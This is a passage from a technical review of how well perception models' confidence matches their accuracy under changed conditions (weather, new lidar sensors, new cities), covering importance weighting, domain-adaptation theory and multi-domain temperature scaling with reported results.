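| Lidar, ordinary data | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Lidar, artificial damage | 0.225 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

Artificial damage more than doubled the confidence error left after plain isotonic regression for the camera and nearly quadrupled it for the lidar. The error was still far lower than with no correction. Adding density information reduced it only slightly further, except in the move from Boston to Singapore, where it removed more than a quarter of the remaining error.

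Density information also had opposite effects in different conditions, which the averages don't show. For the lidar, it reduced the error from 0.110 to 0.093 when the sensors were misaligned, but raised it from 0.074 to 0.090 in snow and from 0.064 to 0.070 in fog. For the camera, it reduced the error from 0.084 to 0.065 in darkness but raised it from 0.059 to 0.069 in fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but this is true only of the averages.

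The choice of density model affects both speed and error. The model used for these figures takes about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. A simpler one takes 0.6 milliseconds, but with it the camera detector's error under damage was 0.0743, almost the same as the 0.0745 of isotonic regression without density information.

### Road scenes labelled pixel by pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image, so a missed pedestrian counts as a group of wrongly labelled pixels. The ECE of a segmentation network therefore includes misses, which a detector's ECE leaves out. But a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and has little effect on the average, which is dominated by large areas of road and sky.

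Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues, in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained a network on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD100K, which includes rain, snow and night. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 95.5% to 83.9%, and the ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.096. When a second network, trained on scenes from the video game GTA, was tested on real streets, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 60.1% and its ECE rose from 0.002 to 0.234. Both networks had been almost perfectly calibrated on images like those they were trained on, so good calibration in familiar conditions did not predict good calibration in new ones.

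Simple changes to the training images greatly improved calibration. When Cygert and colleagues randomly varied brightness, contrast and colour during training, the ECE on BDD100K fell to 0.051. Repainting some training images in the style of famous paintings reduced it to 0.046. Both methods discourage a network from relying on exact colours and textures, which change with the weather and the camera.

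They then averaged the probabilities of an ensemble, a group of five networks that differed in design and in the changes made to their training images. Networks that learned in different ways tend to disagree about unfamiliar pixels, which lowers the average. If three networks give "car" a probability of 0.90 and two give it 0.10, the ensemble's confidence is only 0.58. The ensemble's ECE was 0.011 both for the move from Cityscapes to BDD100K and for the move from the game to real streets. On the game's images it was 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a single network, so the ensemble was slightly worse calibrated in familiar conditions but much better calibrated elsewhere.

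Ensembles are harder to apply to object detectors than to segmentation networks. Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six copies of each of their detectors and got slightly larger calibration errors than with one copy, even on ordinary data. Every copy of a segmentation network classifies the same pixels, but each copy of a detector predicts its own boxes, so software must work out which boxes refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software often merged the boxes of neighbouring objects.

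More accurate segmentation networks do not solve the problem either. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared recent networks with older ones based on ResNet. The recent networks were much more accurate under shift, and their lead grew as the shift became stronger, but calibration error rose sharply for both groups. Corrections that depend on the image's content reduced this error, especially under strong shifts, where a fixed correction is least likely to be right.

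*On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) supports varying the correction. It tested five networks on seven shifts between datasets and compared seven methods, of which selective scaling worked best. This method uses a second classifier to find predictions that are probably wrong and treats them differently from the rest. The study also found that calibration worsened most when the datasets had different sets of classes. A car sold in a country with unfamiliar vehicles could face such a change in any weather.

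### Removing lidar beams and replacing the lidar

Most tests of new sensors simulate them by altering data from the old sensor. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their lidar detector on scans with some of the beams deleted. With isotonic regression, its calibration error was 0.086, compared with 0.019 on complete scans. Adding density information lowered the error to 0.068. When individual points were deleted instead of beams, the error was only 0.044, so detectors can apparently handle a thinner scan better than one with whole lines missing.

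The camera tests simulate exposure changes in a similar way. With isotonic regression, the error was 0.091 for images that were too bright and 0.084 for images that were too dark, about three times the error on ordinary images. On a real camera, a longer exposure brightens the image and blurs moving objects at the same time, but the benchmark applies brightness and motion blur separately.

Deleting beams also leaves the old sensor's range errors, mounting position and response to different surfaces unchanged. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) tested a real change of sensor. They trained a lidar detector to find cars in KITTI, which was recorded with a 64-beam lidar, and ran it on nuScenes, which was recorded with a 32-beam one. The detector reported a confidence for the class and an uncertainty for each of six numbers that describe the box, such as its position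 and length. They measured the ECE of each output and averaged the seven values.

| Correction | Average ECE on KITTI | Average ECE on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | | 0.030 |

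Corrections fitted on KITTI nearly halved the error on nuScenes, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the corrections generalise well. However, isotonic regression left an error of 0.011 on the KITTI lidar and 0.120 on the nuScenes lidar, about eleven times as much. Its large advantage over temperature scaling on KITTI almost disappeared on nuScenes, which suggests that much of what isotonic regression had fitted was specific to KITTI.

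A small amount of labelled data from the new sensor was more useful than all the calibration data from the old one. However, in a separate test on KITTI, isotonic regression worked with 1% of the calibration data but failed badly with 0.4%. Temperature scaling, which has far fewer parameters to fit, still worked with 0.4%.

The experiment cannot show how much of the added calibration error came from the lidar, because KITTI and nuScenes also differ in location and weather. Feng and colleagues also do not report a separate ECE for the class confidence on nuScenes. On KITTI, the class confidence had an ECE of 0.109 before correction, lower than the average for the seven outputs, so the average may overstate the calibration error for a planner that uses only the class.

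Estimated uncertainty can also increase, as it should, when a sensor provides sparser data. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean aligning a lidar with a camera. Its method estimates the angles between the two sensors and gives a range for each. The ranges were widest for pitch, the up-and-down tilt, whose estimate depends on how finely the lidar samples the scene vertically. This pattern was more pronounced in a dataset recorded with a 16-beam lidar than in KITTI, which used 64 beams, although estimating an angle is a different task from recognising a pedestrian.

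Resolution can affect calibration even through the rule for deciding whether a detection is correct. If a 40-by-40-pixel box is off by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is 0.91. The same error gives a 4-by-4-pixel box an overlap of 0.39, which counts as wrong under the usual threshold of 0.50. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that this makes overlap unsuitable for the tiny figures in infrared drone images, and replaces it with a measure that does not depend on size. The paper considers overlap stable for vehicle cameras, where objects are usually larger. But distant pedestrians cover fewer pixels on a lower-resolution sensor, which brings them closer to the size at which the problem begins.

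Outside driving, Roschewitz and colleagues' results on new medical scanners also come from real equipment changes. Lehmann and colleagues simulated changes in their satellite tests by degrading existing images instead of using images from another satellite.

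## Why researchers assume several labelled source domains

A correction fitted on one dataset may or may not help on another. Feng and colleagues' lidar corrections nearly halved the error on a new sensor, while a correction that Kuzucu and colleagues fitted on Objects365 made a detector worse on COCO. Gong and colleagues try to reduce this risk by fitting the correction on labelled data from several conditions. Their argument has four premises:

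1. Confidence calibrated on one source domain often stops matching accuracy in a different target domain.
2. Domain adaptation, which corrects for the difference, needs at least unlabelled data from the target domain.
3. That data may not exist yet, for example before a car's first blizzard or the first day of a new sensor.
4. Labelled data from several other conditions often does exist, and a varied collection is more likely to resemble the target than a single source is.

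The evidence is good for the first two premises and weaker for the other two.

### Calibration fitted on one source

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) show that a correction can fail even when the right answer for each input stays the same. They generated artificial points in two classes and spread them differently in the source and the target. Isotonic regression fitted on the source worked well there. Of the source points given a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive. In the target, nearly all the points in that range were positive, and the classifier was worse calibrated with the correction than without it.

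The classifier was miscalibrated on the target because it gave the same probability to points whose true probabilities differed, and the target contained those points in different proportions than the source did. A classifier that had learned the true probabilities would have been calibrated in both domains.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration on real images. A network trained and calibrated on two collections of handwritten and street-number digits had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 on those collections and 0.162 on a third. This supports the first premise but counts against the fourth, because two source domains did not prevent the increase.

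### How importance weighting works

A developer who has unlabelled images from the target can correct for the change in conditions by giving some source images more weight than others. The weight of an image x is the density ratio

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

where P_T(x) is how often x occurs in the target and P_S(x) is how often it occurs in the source. Let L(x) be the average loss on image x at some temperature, such as the negative log-likelihood. Then

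target loss = Σ P_T(x) × L(x) = Σ P_S(x) × w(x) × L(x)

The last expression is an average over source images, for which the developer has labels. The developer can therefore estimate the loss in the target without any target labels and pick the temperature that minimizes it. The equation assumes covariate shift, under which L(x) is the same in both domains because the right answer for x has not changed. It also assumes that every image that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, since otherwise the ratio would require dividing by zero.

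Suppose a car will drive mostly in fog, and images differ only in their weather. Almost all images in source A show clear days, while source B contains equal shares of three kinds of weather.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Variance of w | Value of 1,000 weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, share of images | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | | |
| Source A, share of images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | |
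| Source A, weight per image | 0.11 | 3.3 | 60 | 36 | 27 |
| Source B, share of images | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |
| Source B, weight per image | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 725 |

The weighted estimate is right on average for both sources, but it is much less stable for source A. Of 1,000 images from A, only 10 show fog, and those 10 carry 60% of the total weight. A wrong label or an unusual scene in just one of them shifts the estimate noticeably.

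Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, work out how much data such weighting wastes. The main term in their bound on the estimate's error grows with √(E[w²] / m), where m is the number of source images and E[w²] is the average squared weight. The average weight is always 1, so E[w²] equals Var(w) + 1, where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. Therefore m weighted source images are worth roughly m / (Var(w) + 1) target images. That is 1,000 / 37, or about 27, for source A and 1,000 / 1.38, or about 725, for source B.

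If the source has no fog, the ratio for fog is unbounded and no amount of data helps, because 60% of the target images show fog. Even some overlap may not be enough. Cortes and colleagues simulated a source whose points were spread only 0.3 times as widely as the target's, and the classifier they trained with the correct weights still had an error close to 50% after 5,000 examples. When the source was 0.75 times as widely spread, the classifier learned quickly.

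### Single-source methods from 2020

In practice nobody knows the density ratio of two sets of photographs. Three papers from 2020 estimate it by training a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source images from target images. If equal numbers of both go into training and the discriminator gives an image a probability g of coming from the source, the weight is

w = (1 − g) / g

An image with g = 0.25 gets a weight of 3. Rare images are a problem because a small error in g greatly changes their weight. The fog images in source A should get g = 0.016 and a weight of 60. If the discriminator outputs 0.030 instead, their weight drops to 32. An error of the same size for fog images in source B would change their weight only from 1.8 to 1.7.

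In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on calibration error in the target domain. One term in the bound is the discriminator's error multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest weight. The multiplier is about 61 when U = 1.8 and nearly 14 million when U = 60. The bound is far too loose to predict real errors, but it explains why they try to keep the weights small. They train the network so that its features (its internal description of an image) look alike in both domains. This makes the source and target overlap more, which shrinks the weights.

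Pampari and Ermon also compute the weights from features, because two sets of raw images hardly overlap. But a network can make the features of foggy and clear images similar by discarding the details that fog hides, including details that distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. The covariate shift assumption may then fail for the features even if it held for the images, as explained in the earlier discussion of invertible transformations.

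Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, propose TransCal, which changes the weighted estimate in two ways. First, it raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which it fits along with the temperature. For example, a power of 0.5 turns a weight of 60 into 7.7. Second, it corrects the estimate using quantities whose true average is known. If the weights in a sample average 1.2 instead of 1, and images with large weights tend to have large errors, the estimate is probably too high, so TransCal lowers it.

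The table shows the ECE of networks that Wang and colleagues had already adapted to the target domain. Office-Home contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles, and the figures for it are averages over six pairs of styles. The last row shows the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could achieve with target labels.

| Correction | Office-Home | Photographs to sketches | Computer-made images to photographs |
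|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.305 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.291 |
| Park and colleagues' weighting | 0.180 | 0.142 | 0.304 |
| TransCal | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.161 |
| Temperature scaling with target labels | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.074 |

Ordinary temperature scaling on the source reduced the ECE in all three tests, so a correction from one source can help but still fall short. Simple weighting was no better than ordinary scaling overall. TransCal was much better than both, but its ECE was still about twice what would have been possible with target labels.

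A further test on Office-Home, with another adapted network, suggests that unstable estimates are the main difficulty. TransCal had an ECE of 0.135, which rose to 0.145 without the step that shrinks large weights and to 0.186 without the step that stabilises the estimate. Ordinary temperature scaling did better than this last version, with an ECE of 0.168.

Wang and colleagues also found that domain adaptation can harm calibration. The adapted networks were more accurate in the target domain than networks trained only on the source, but their ECE was higher. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in new domains, there is no standard method yet for adapting a detector for both accuracy and calibration.

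*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) criticises importance weighting for making little use of the target images. The method uses them to train the discriminator but still fits the temperature on source images. The network is usually more accurate on source images, so the resulting confidence tends to be too high.

### What a varied calibration set changes

Without target images, a developer cannot train a discriminator or compute weights. Gong and colleagues therefore give every calibration image a weight of 1, which is what the true weights average, and try to choose calibration domains for which 1 is not far wrong. Their theory bounds the error that this causes. Let w now be the ratio between the target and the pooled calibration domains, and let E mean an average over the calibration data. The derivation has three steps:

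1. The loss on the calibration data is E[L] and the loss in the target is E[w × L], so the difference between them is E[(1 − w) × L].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference is at most the square root of E[(1 − w)²] × E[L²].
3. Because w has an average of 1, E[(1 − w)²] is the variance of w.

The result is

|calibration loss − target loss| ≤ √( Var(w) × E[L²] )

Gong and colleagues then replace the right-hand side with a simpler but larger expression, ½ × (Var(w) + E[L²]). If the calibration data has exactly the same mix of images as the target, Var(w) is zero and the original bound is zero, as it should be, but the simpler bound is still ½ × E[L²].

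To see how tight the two bounds are, suppose that at some temperature the loss is 0.2 for every clear image, 0.5 for every rain image and 1.2 for every fog image. The loss in the target is then 0.89.

| Calibration data | Loss on that data | True difference from target | First bound | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 18.0 |
| Source B | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
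| Same mix as the target | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

If the loss on the calibration data differs from the target loss by at most 0.1 at every temperature, the temperature that looks best on the calibration data has a target loss at most 0.2 above the lowest that any temperature achieves. The gap can reach 0.2 because the calibration data can understate the loss of the chosen temperature by 0.1 and overstate the loss of the best one by 0.1. This bound applies to the loss, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not directly limit the ECE.

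More images from source A would not reduce the difference of 0.65, because that difference comes from the mix of weather. Importance weighting gives an estimate that is right on average but needs many images to become stable. The figures of 27 and 725 apply only to a developer who can compute the weights.

The number of domains does not appear in the bound, and several domains help only if they add the kinds of images the target will contain. Images taken on clear days in ten cities would still include no fog, whereas a single domain with plenty of fog, rain and clear weather could work well.

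A varied set offers some protection before anyone knows what the target will be. With source B, no mix of clear days, rain and fog can produce a weight above 3, so 1,000 images are always worth at least 333. With source A, a target that is all fog produces a weight of 100, and 1,000 images are worth only 10. The same reasoning applies to whole domains. If a developer pools five equally large domains and one of them matches the target exactly, no weight can exceed 5, so the pool keeps at least a fifth of its value even if the other four are useless.

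### Whether target data is really missing

Gong and colleagues call their assumption more realistic than domain adaptation when the sensor platform is new, the weather is extreme or the terrain is unexplored. They give no evidence from driving for this claim, and their experiments use drawings, photographs and scenes from a computer game. How realistic the assumption is depends on whether the sensor, the weather or the terrain changes.

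The assumption that no target data are available in advance fits extreme weather best. A blizzard can arrive within hours, and the car has to act on its confidence while the first target images are still coming in. At 10 frames a second, one camera records 36,000 unlabelled images in an hour. But most of them show the same few roads and vehicles, so a discriminator trained on them might learn to recognise a particular street instead of snow. A fleet can gather and share more varied images, so only the first cars to meet a condition lack target data. The developer would still have to fit a new correction and check it before sending it to the other cars.

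A planned change of city fits less well, because a company can send test cars with human drivers before it opens a service. The same is true of a planned change of sensor, because engineers test a new lidar on the road before they sell cars that carry it. Such tests produce unlabelled target data, so when a change is planned, the time without any target data depends mostly on the developer's schedule.

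A developer can also use the two approaches in sequence. Gong and colleagues point out that unlabelled target images, once they arrive, can be used to estimate density ratios and choose the calibration domains, or parts of them, that best fit the target. A car could start the winter with a correction from several older domains, then get a better one using images from the first storm.

### Who supplies the labels

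Gong and colleagues' method doesn't need unlabelled images from the new domain, but it does need labelled images from several old ones. Labelled images cost more than unlabelled ones because people have to produce or check the labels. Temperature scaling needs few of them, though. In the Office-Home experiments, the calibration set used 20% of each calibration domain, or about 490 to 890 labelled pictures per domain. Street scenes take more work to label than pictures of a single object, because someone has to mark every vehicle and pedestrian.

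Public driving datasets already supply labelled data of this kind, and researchers can use them without paying for the labels again.

| What varies | Examples | Obstacle to pooling them |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | ACDC has fog, rain, snow and night; BDD100K includes rain, snow and night; DAWN has bad-weather traffic | Camera and location change along with the weather |
| City | nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore; Cityscapes covers German streets | Traffic and road signs differ as well |
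| Lidar | KITTI used 64 beams and nuScenes 32 | Location and weather differ too |

These datasets make the fourth premise plausible for cameras in familiar kinds of bad weather. However, pooling them creates a problem, because each has its own labelling rules. Where those rules disagree, as with the scooter rider earlier, the same image has two correct labels, so the covariate shift assumption fails within the calibration data.

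The assumption of several labelled source domains is weaker for a newly designed sensor. No older dataset contains its output, so all the calibration data comes from other sensors. A developer could reduce the cost of labels by mounting the new sensor next to an old one and transferring the object positions that people have marked in the old sensor's data. But this would produce recordings from the target sensor, so the developer would no longer need to assume that target data is missing.

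Private fleets may hold much more labelled bad-weather data than the public datasets do, but outsiders have little way of checking. NHTSA has asked how much of Tesla's data shows such conditions, and no public answer is known.

### When fog changes the right answer

Importance weighting and Gong and colleagues' bound both assume covariate shift. Dense fog can violate this assumption. In the earlier example of identical grey smudges, 2 of 100 smudges were pedestrians on clear days, compared with 80 of 400 in fog. Importance weighting would give the clear-day smudges more weight because smudges are more common in fog, but the classifier would still learn from their labels that 2% are pedestrians, when the rate in fog is 20%.

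Adding a calibration domain with labelled fog images corrects for the change in how often a smudge is a pedestrian, as well as for the change in the mix of inputs, provided that the new fog hides objects in a similar way. The theory does not cover the first of these corrections. If the developer pools the clear-day and fog images, the set contains 500 smudges, of which 82 are pedestrians. The corrected probability would be about 0.16, which is slightly too low for fog but far better than 0.02, and a car with a braking threshold of 0.05 would now brake.

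Developers also can't easily test whether covariate shift holds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when there are vastly more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and the target. This is normally the case for photographs. If the two sets share no images, developers have no pair of labels that could contradict the assumption that an image's correct label is the same in both.

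### What no method can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues use this gap to prove that assuming covariate shift alone does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each image has a haze level between 0 and 1. The classifier has to choose one cut-off and answer "pedestrian" below it and "no pedestrian" above it.

In the source, all haze levels are equally common. The right answer is "no pedestrian" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "pedestrian" everywhere else. The classifier answers "pedestrian" below a cut-off and "no pedestrian" above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only for the haziest tenth of the images. All target images have haze levels above 0.9. Importance weighting gives all the weight to those levels, so the cut-off moves to 1 and the classifier answers "pedestrian" for every target image.

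| Right answer in the target | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, as in the source | 100% | 0% |
| No pedestrian | 0% | 100% |

The developer has the same labelled source images and unlabelled target images in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the data whether weighting will help. The second case violates covariate shift. To remove this violation, Ben-David and colleagues let the source and the target use slightly different haze levels, like the odd and even marks on a ruler. Because no level occurs in both domains, both versions of the target satisfy covariate shift.

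From this they prove that, for any learning method and any number of examples, the target can be labelled so that the method's error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. This holds even if some classifier is accurate in both domains. A second theorem shows that covariate shift is also insufficient when the two sets of inputs are very similar but no single classifier works well in both domains. Similar inputs and a classifier that works well in both domains are enough together, and adding covariate shift does not strengthen the guarantee.

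The theorems are about accuracy, but the same construction also rules out guaranteed calibration. Suppose a classifier answers "no pedestrian" for every image in the target domain. This answer is always right in one version of the domain and always wrong in the other. Whatever confidence the classifier reports, that confidence is off by at least 0.5 in one of the versions.

Adding source domains avoids this result only if they cover the missing inputs, because a pool of several domains is mathematically one larger source. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a stronger negative result for the features that a network learns. If they help in some target domain, they do worse than ignoring the input in infinitely many others. This is because covariate shift does not restrict the labels of inputs that the source lacks.

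These are worst cases, and the labels of real snowy scenes are not chosen to make a classifier fail. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Their theorems show that its success must come from some further resemblance between the domains, such as pedestrians keeping roughly the same outline in snow. Gong and colleagues assume a resemblance of this kind in their fourth premise.

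Unlabelled target data can make up for part of the missing knowledge. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled target images, and the number of labelled source images stays modest. This is a good reason to collect target images as soon as they become available, even when researchers already have several source domains.

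### How many domains would be enough

The fourth premise is that a varied collection is "more likely" to resemble the target, a phrase that has a precise meaning only if some process produces the domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume such a process in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, where past and future domains are random draws from the same large family. They also assume that at least one available classifier has a reasonably low error, such as 30%, in every domain of the family. They then calculate how many domains a developer must sample to find a classifier that does acceptably well in nearly all new ones.

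The answer depends on how many domains can vary independently. Researchers measure how flexible a set of classifiers is by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues define a similar measure for domains and show that it is never much larger than d. If all the domains are alike, this measure can be as low as 1, however complicated the classifiers are.

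This is the best theoretical support for using several domains, but it may not cover a car's first blizzard. If all the sampled domains come from warm cities, a blizzard is not a random draw from the same family. Even when the blizzard is such a draw, the guarantee can fail in a small share of new domains, and rare weather may be among them. The theorem also concerns accuracy, so applying it to calibration requires a further argument.

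Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption of random draws and let an adversary choose all the domains. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool developed with data from large hospitals for use in remote areas. If all the source populations are identical and the target is very different, no number of sources can guarantee success, so they aim only for a classifier that does about as well in the target as the worst classifier that performed acceptably in every source. If the sources are uninformative, that worst classifier may be very bad, which would make the guarantee useless.

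Under this goal, the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to k × d, where k is the number of source domains. If the developer also accepts classifiers that fail in a small fixed share of the sources, such as 1%, the number needed no longer grows with k. For a car, the reduction in labelling could be not worth the risk, since the one source in a hundred where the classifier fails might be the only one with snow.

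*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead examines what a developer can conclude about a classifier's loss in an unseen domain. Source data and a diagram of what causes what are often not enough to determine this loss, but they may be enough to calculate an upper limit on it. For a car, such a limit could be more useful than an estimate, but it would be only as reliable as the assumptions about how snow or a new sensor changes the image.

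The 2026 paper by Dwork and colleagues also has a surprising result about labelled target data. In the worst case, a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the number of source examples required. It starts to help only when it is nearly large enough to train the classifier without any source data, at roughly

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where ε is the acceptable extra error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This appears to conflict with Feng and colleagues' lidar experiment, in which 1% of the nuScenes labels was more useful for calibration than all the calibration data from KITTI. The likely explanation is that training a classifier and adjusting its confidence are problems of very different sizes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about a million examples for d = 10,000 but only about 400 for d = 1. Temperature scaling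 fits one number, so a few hundred labelled images from the first snowy day might be enough to correct the confidence of a classifier that would need vastly more to learn from scratch.

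## How well calibration from several domains works in tests

Gong and colleagues argue that labelled data from several domains makes a correction more likely to suit a new domain. A developer who has that data must still decide which temperature to use for each new image. Gong and colleagues tested three ways of choosing it, and later researchers have proposed others.

### Three ways to set the temperature

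All three methods start with a trained classifier and don't change which class it predicts. The simplest pools the labelled images from all the calibration domains and fits one temperature to them.

The nearest-cluster method has four steps:

1. Run the calibration images through the network and record the features of each one, which are the numbers the network computes just before the raw scores.
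2. Sort the images into groups with similar features, using a standard procedure called k-means clustering. Gong and colleagues used eight or nine groups and found that the exact number made little difference.
3. Fit a separate temperature to each group.
4. For a new image, find the group whose average features are closest and use its temperature.

The groups need not match the domains. A foggy street and a snowy one may fall into the same group if the network produces similar features for them.

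The regression method uses the same groups but fits a linear formula that predicts a group's temperature from its average features. It then applies the formula to each new image's features. Gong and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which averages the scaled scores from all three methods.

Suppose a single feature measures haze, and the best temperatures are 1.2 for clear images (haze 0), 2.1 for rain (haze 1) and 3.0 for fog (haze 2). The shared temperature is 2.0, and a new image from a blizzard has a haze of 3. The table shows the confidence each method gives to an image when there are two classes and their scores differ by 4.

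| Image | Shared temperature | Nearest cluster | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fog | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Blizzard | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The nearest-cluster method can't use a temperature above 3.0, the highest in the calibration data. The regression extends the trend to 3.9, which helps only if the trend continues. With real features the trend is hard to find, because the network used in these tests describes each image with 512 numbers and the regression has only eight or nine groups to learn from. Many different formulas fit those groups perfectly but predict different temperatures for a new image.

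The ensemble is equivalent to a single temperature of 3 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃). For the blizzard image, this temperature is about 2.75, which gives a confidence of 0.81.

### Results on pictures in different styles

The first test used Office-Home, whose four styles are clip art, art, product pictures and ordinary photographs ("Real"). Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on one style, used two others as calibration domains and tested on the fourth, in all 12 combinations. The table gives the average ECE for each target style.

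| Correction | Clip art | Art | Product | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.093 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Temperature fitted on the training style | 0.180 | 0.108 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| One shared temperature | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Nearest cluster | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| Regression | 0.120 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
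| Ensemble | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted with target labels | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

A temperature fitted on the training style gave worse calibration than no correction on every target. Adding the extra domains made calibration better than no correction on average, but the three methods hardly differed, so most of the gain came from the added data rather than the clustering.

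Clustering mattered more on DomainNet, a much larger collection with 345 classes in six styles. Each test used two styles for training, three for calibration and one as the target, which gives 60 combinations. The average ECE was 0.170 without correction and 0.169 with a temperature from the training styles. The nearest-cluster method reduced it to 0.064, one shared temperature to 0.078 and the regression to 0.093. Using target labels would have reduced it to 0.020. In one combination the regression raised the ECE from 0.194 to 0.276, as one might expect from a formula based on so few groups.

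The best results came from the computer game StarCraft II, where each domain was a different map. With four maps for training, four for calibration and two as targets, the ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.063, close to the 0.052 reached with target labels. Maps of one game resemble random draws from a single family, which is the case where using several domains should, in theory, work well.

Gong and colleagues also report that their ensemble's ECE on Office-Home was 0.089 lower than that of TransCal, the method of Wang and colleagues that uses unlabelled target images. This comparison is weak. They copied the TransCal figures from the earlier paper, which used a different classifier, one that its developers had already adapted to the target. To allow for the difference, they compute an improvement ratio from each paper's own figures:

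improvement ratio = (ECE_source − ECE_method) / (ECE_source − ECE_target)

ECE_source is the error with a temperature from the training domain, and ECE_target is the error with target labels. The ratio was 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.25 for TransCal. But the ratio uses ECE_source as its baseline, and that error was higher than the error with no correction. Compared with the uncorrected classifier, the ensemble removed only about 45% of the error that target labels would have removed.

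### When extra domains make confidence worse

A classifier trained on product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs had an ECE of 0.046 without correction and 0.108 with one shared temperature. The calibration domains were clip art and art, where its uncorrected ECE was 0.158 and 0.125. A temperature high enough for those styles probably made the classifier underconfident on photographs, which were easier to classify.

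The ensemble is less extreme, but it also raised the ECE in 4 of the 12 combinations, including all three where the uncorrected ECE was below 0.05. A self-driving car would have a similar problem if a correction learned in fog and rain made its classifier underconfident in a new city with good weather.

DomainNet shows how much a single unsuitable domain can matter. One of its styles, Quickdraw, consists of crude line drawings. The table covers the ten combinations with photographs as the target.

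| Calibration domains | Combinations | No correction | One shared temperature | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include Quickdraw | 6 | 0.111 | 0.164 | 0.096 |
| Do not include Quickdraw | 4 | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

With Quickdraw in the pool, a shared temperature made calibration worse on balance. The nearest-cluster method limited the damage, presumably because few photographs are similar enough to line drawings to be assigned the drawings' temperature. The comparison is somewhat confounded because Quickdraw was in the training data whenever it was not in the pool. Still, the result fits the density ratio argument, in which a domain unlike the target dilutes the useful images.

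Gong and colleagues also arranged the styles by realism and found the lowest errors for targets near the middle. On DomainNet, the nearest-cluster method had an ECE of 0.030 for sketches, 0.081 for Quickdraw and 0.094 for photographs. A style at either end of the range has neighbours on only one side to base its correction on.

Part of this pattern could reflect how hard each style is to classify. On Office-Home, the classifiers labeled only 38% of clip art correctly. But the pattern remains after subtracting the error that calibrating with target labels would have left. The ensemble's excess error was 0.072 for clip art, 0.006 for art, 0.006 for product pictures and 0.020 for photographs. If weather can be ordered in the same way, a record blizzard lies at one end of the range, where these methods are weakest. This is only an analogy, because the styles were not arranged to imitate weather.

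### A separate temperature for each image

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) began *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* by showing that pooled data can hide calibration errors in single domains. They fitted one temperature to ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. They treated each combination of kind and level as a domain, and the undamaged photographs as one more, for a total of 76. The classifier looked far better calibrated on the pooled data than on most individual domains.

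They therefore measure the ECE in each domain and average the results. For the earlier classifier, whose confidence is always 0.80, the pooled ECE is zero but the average is 0.15.

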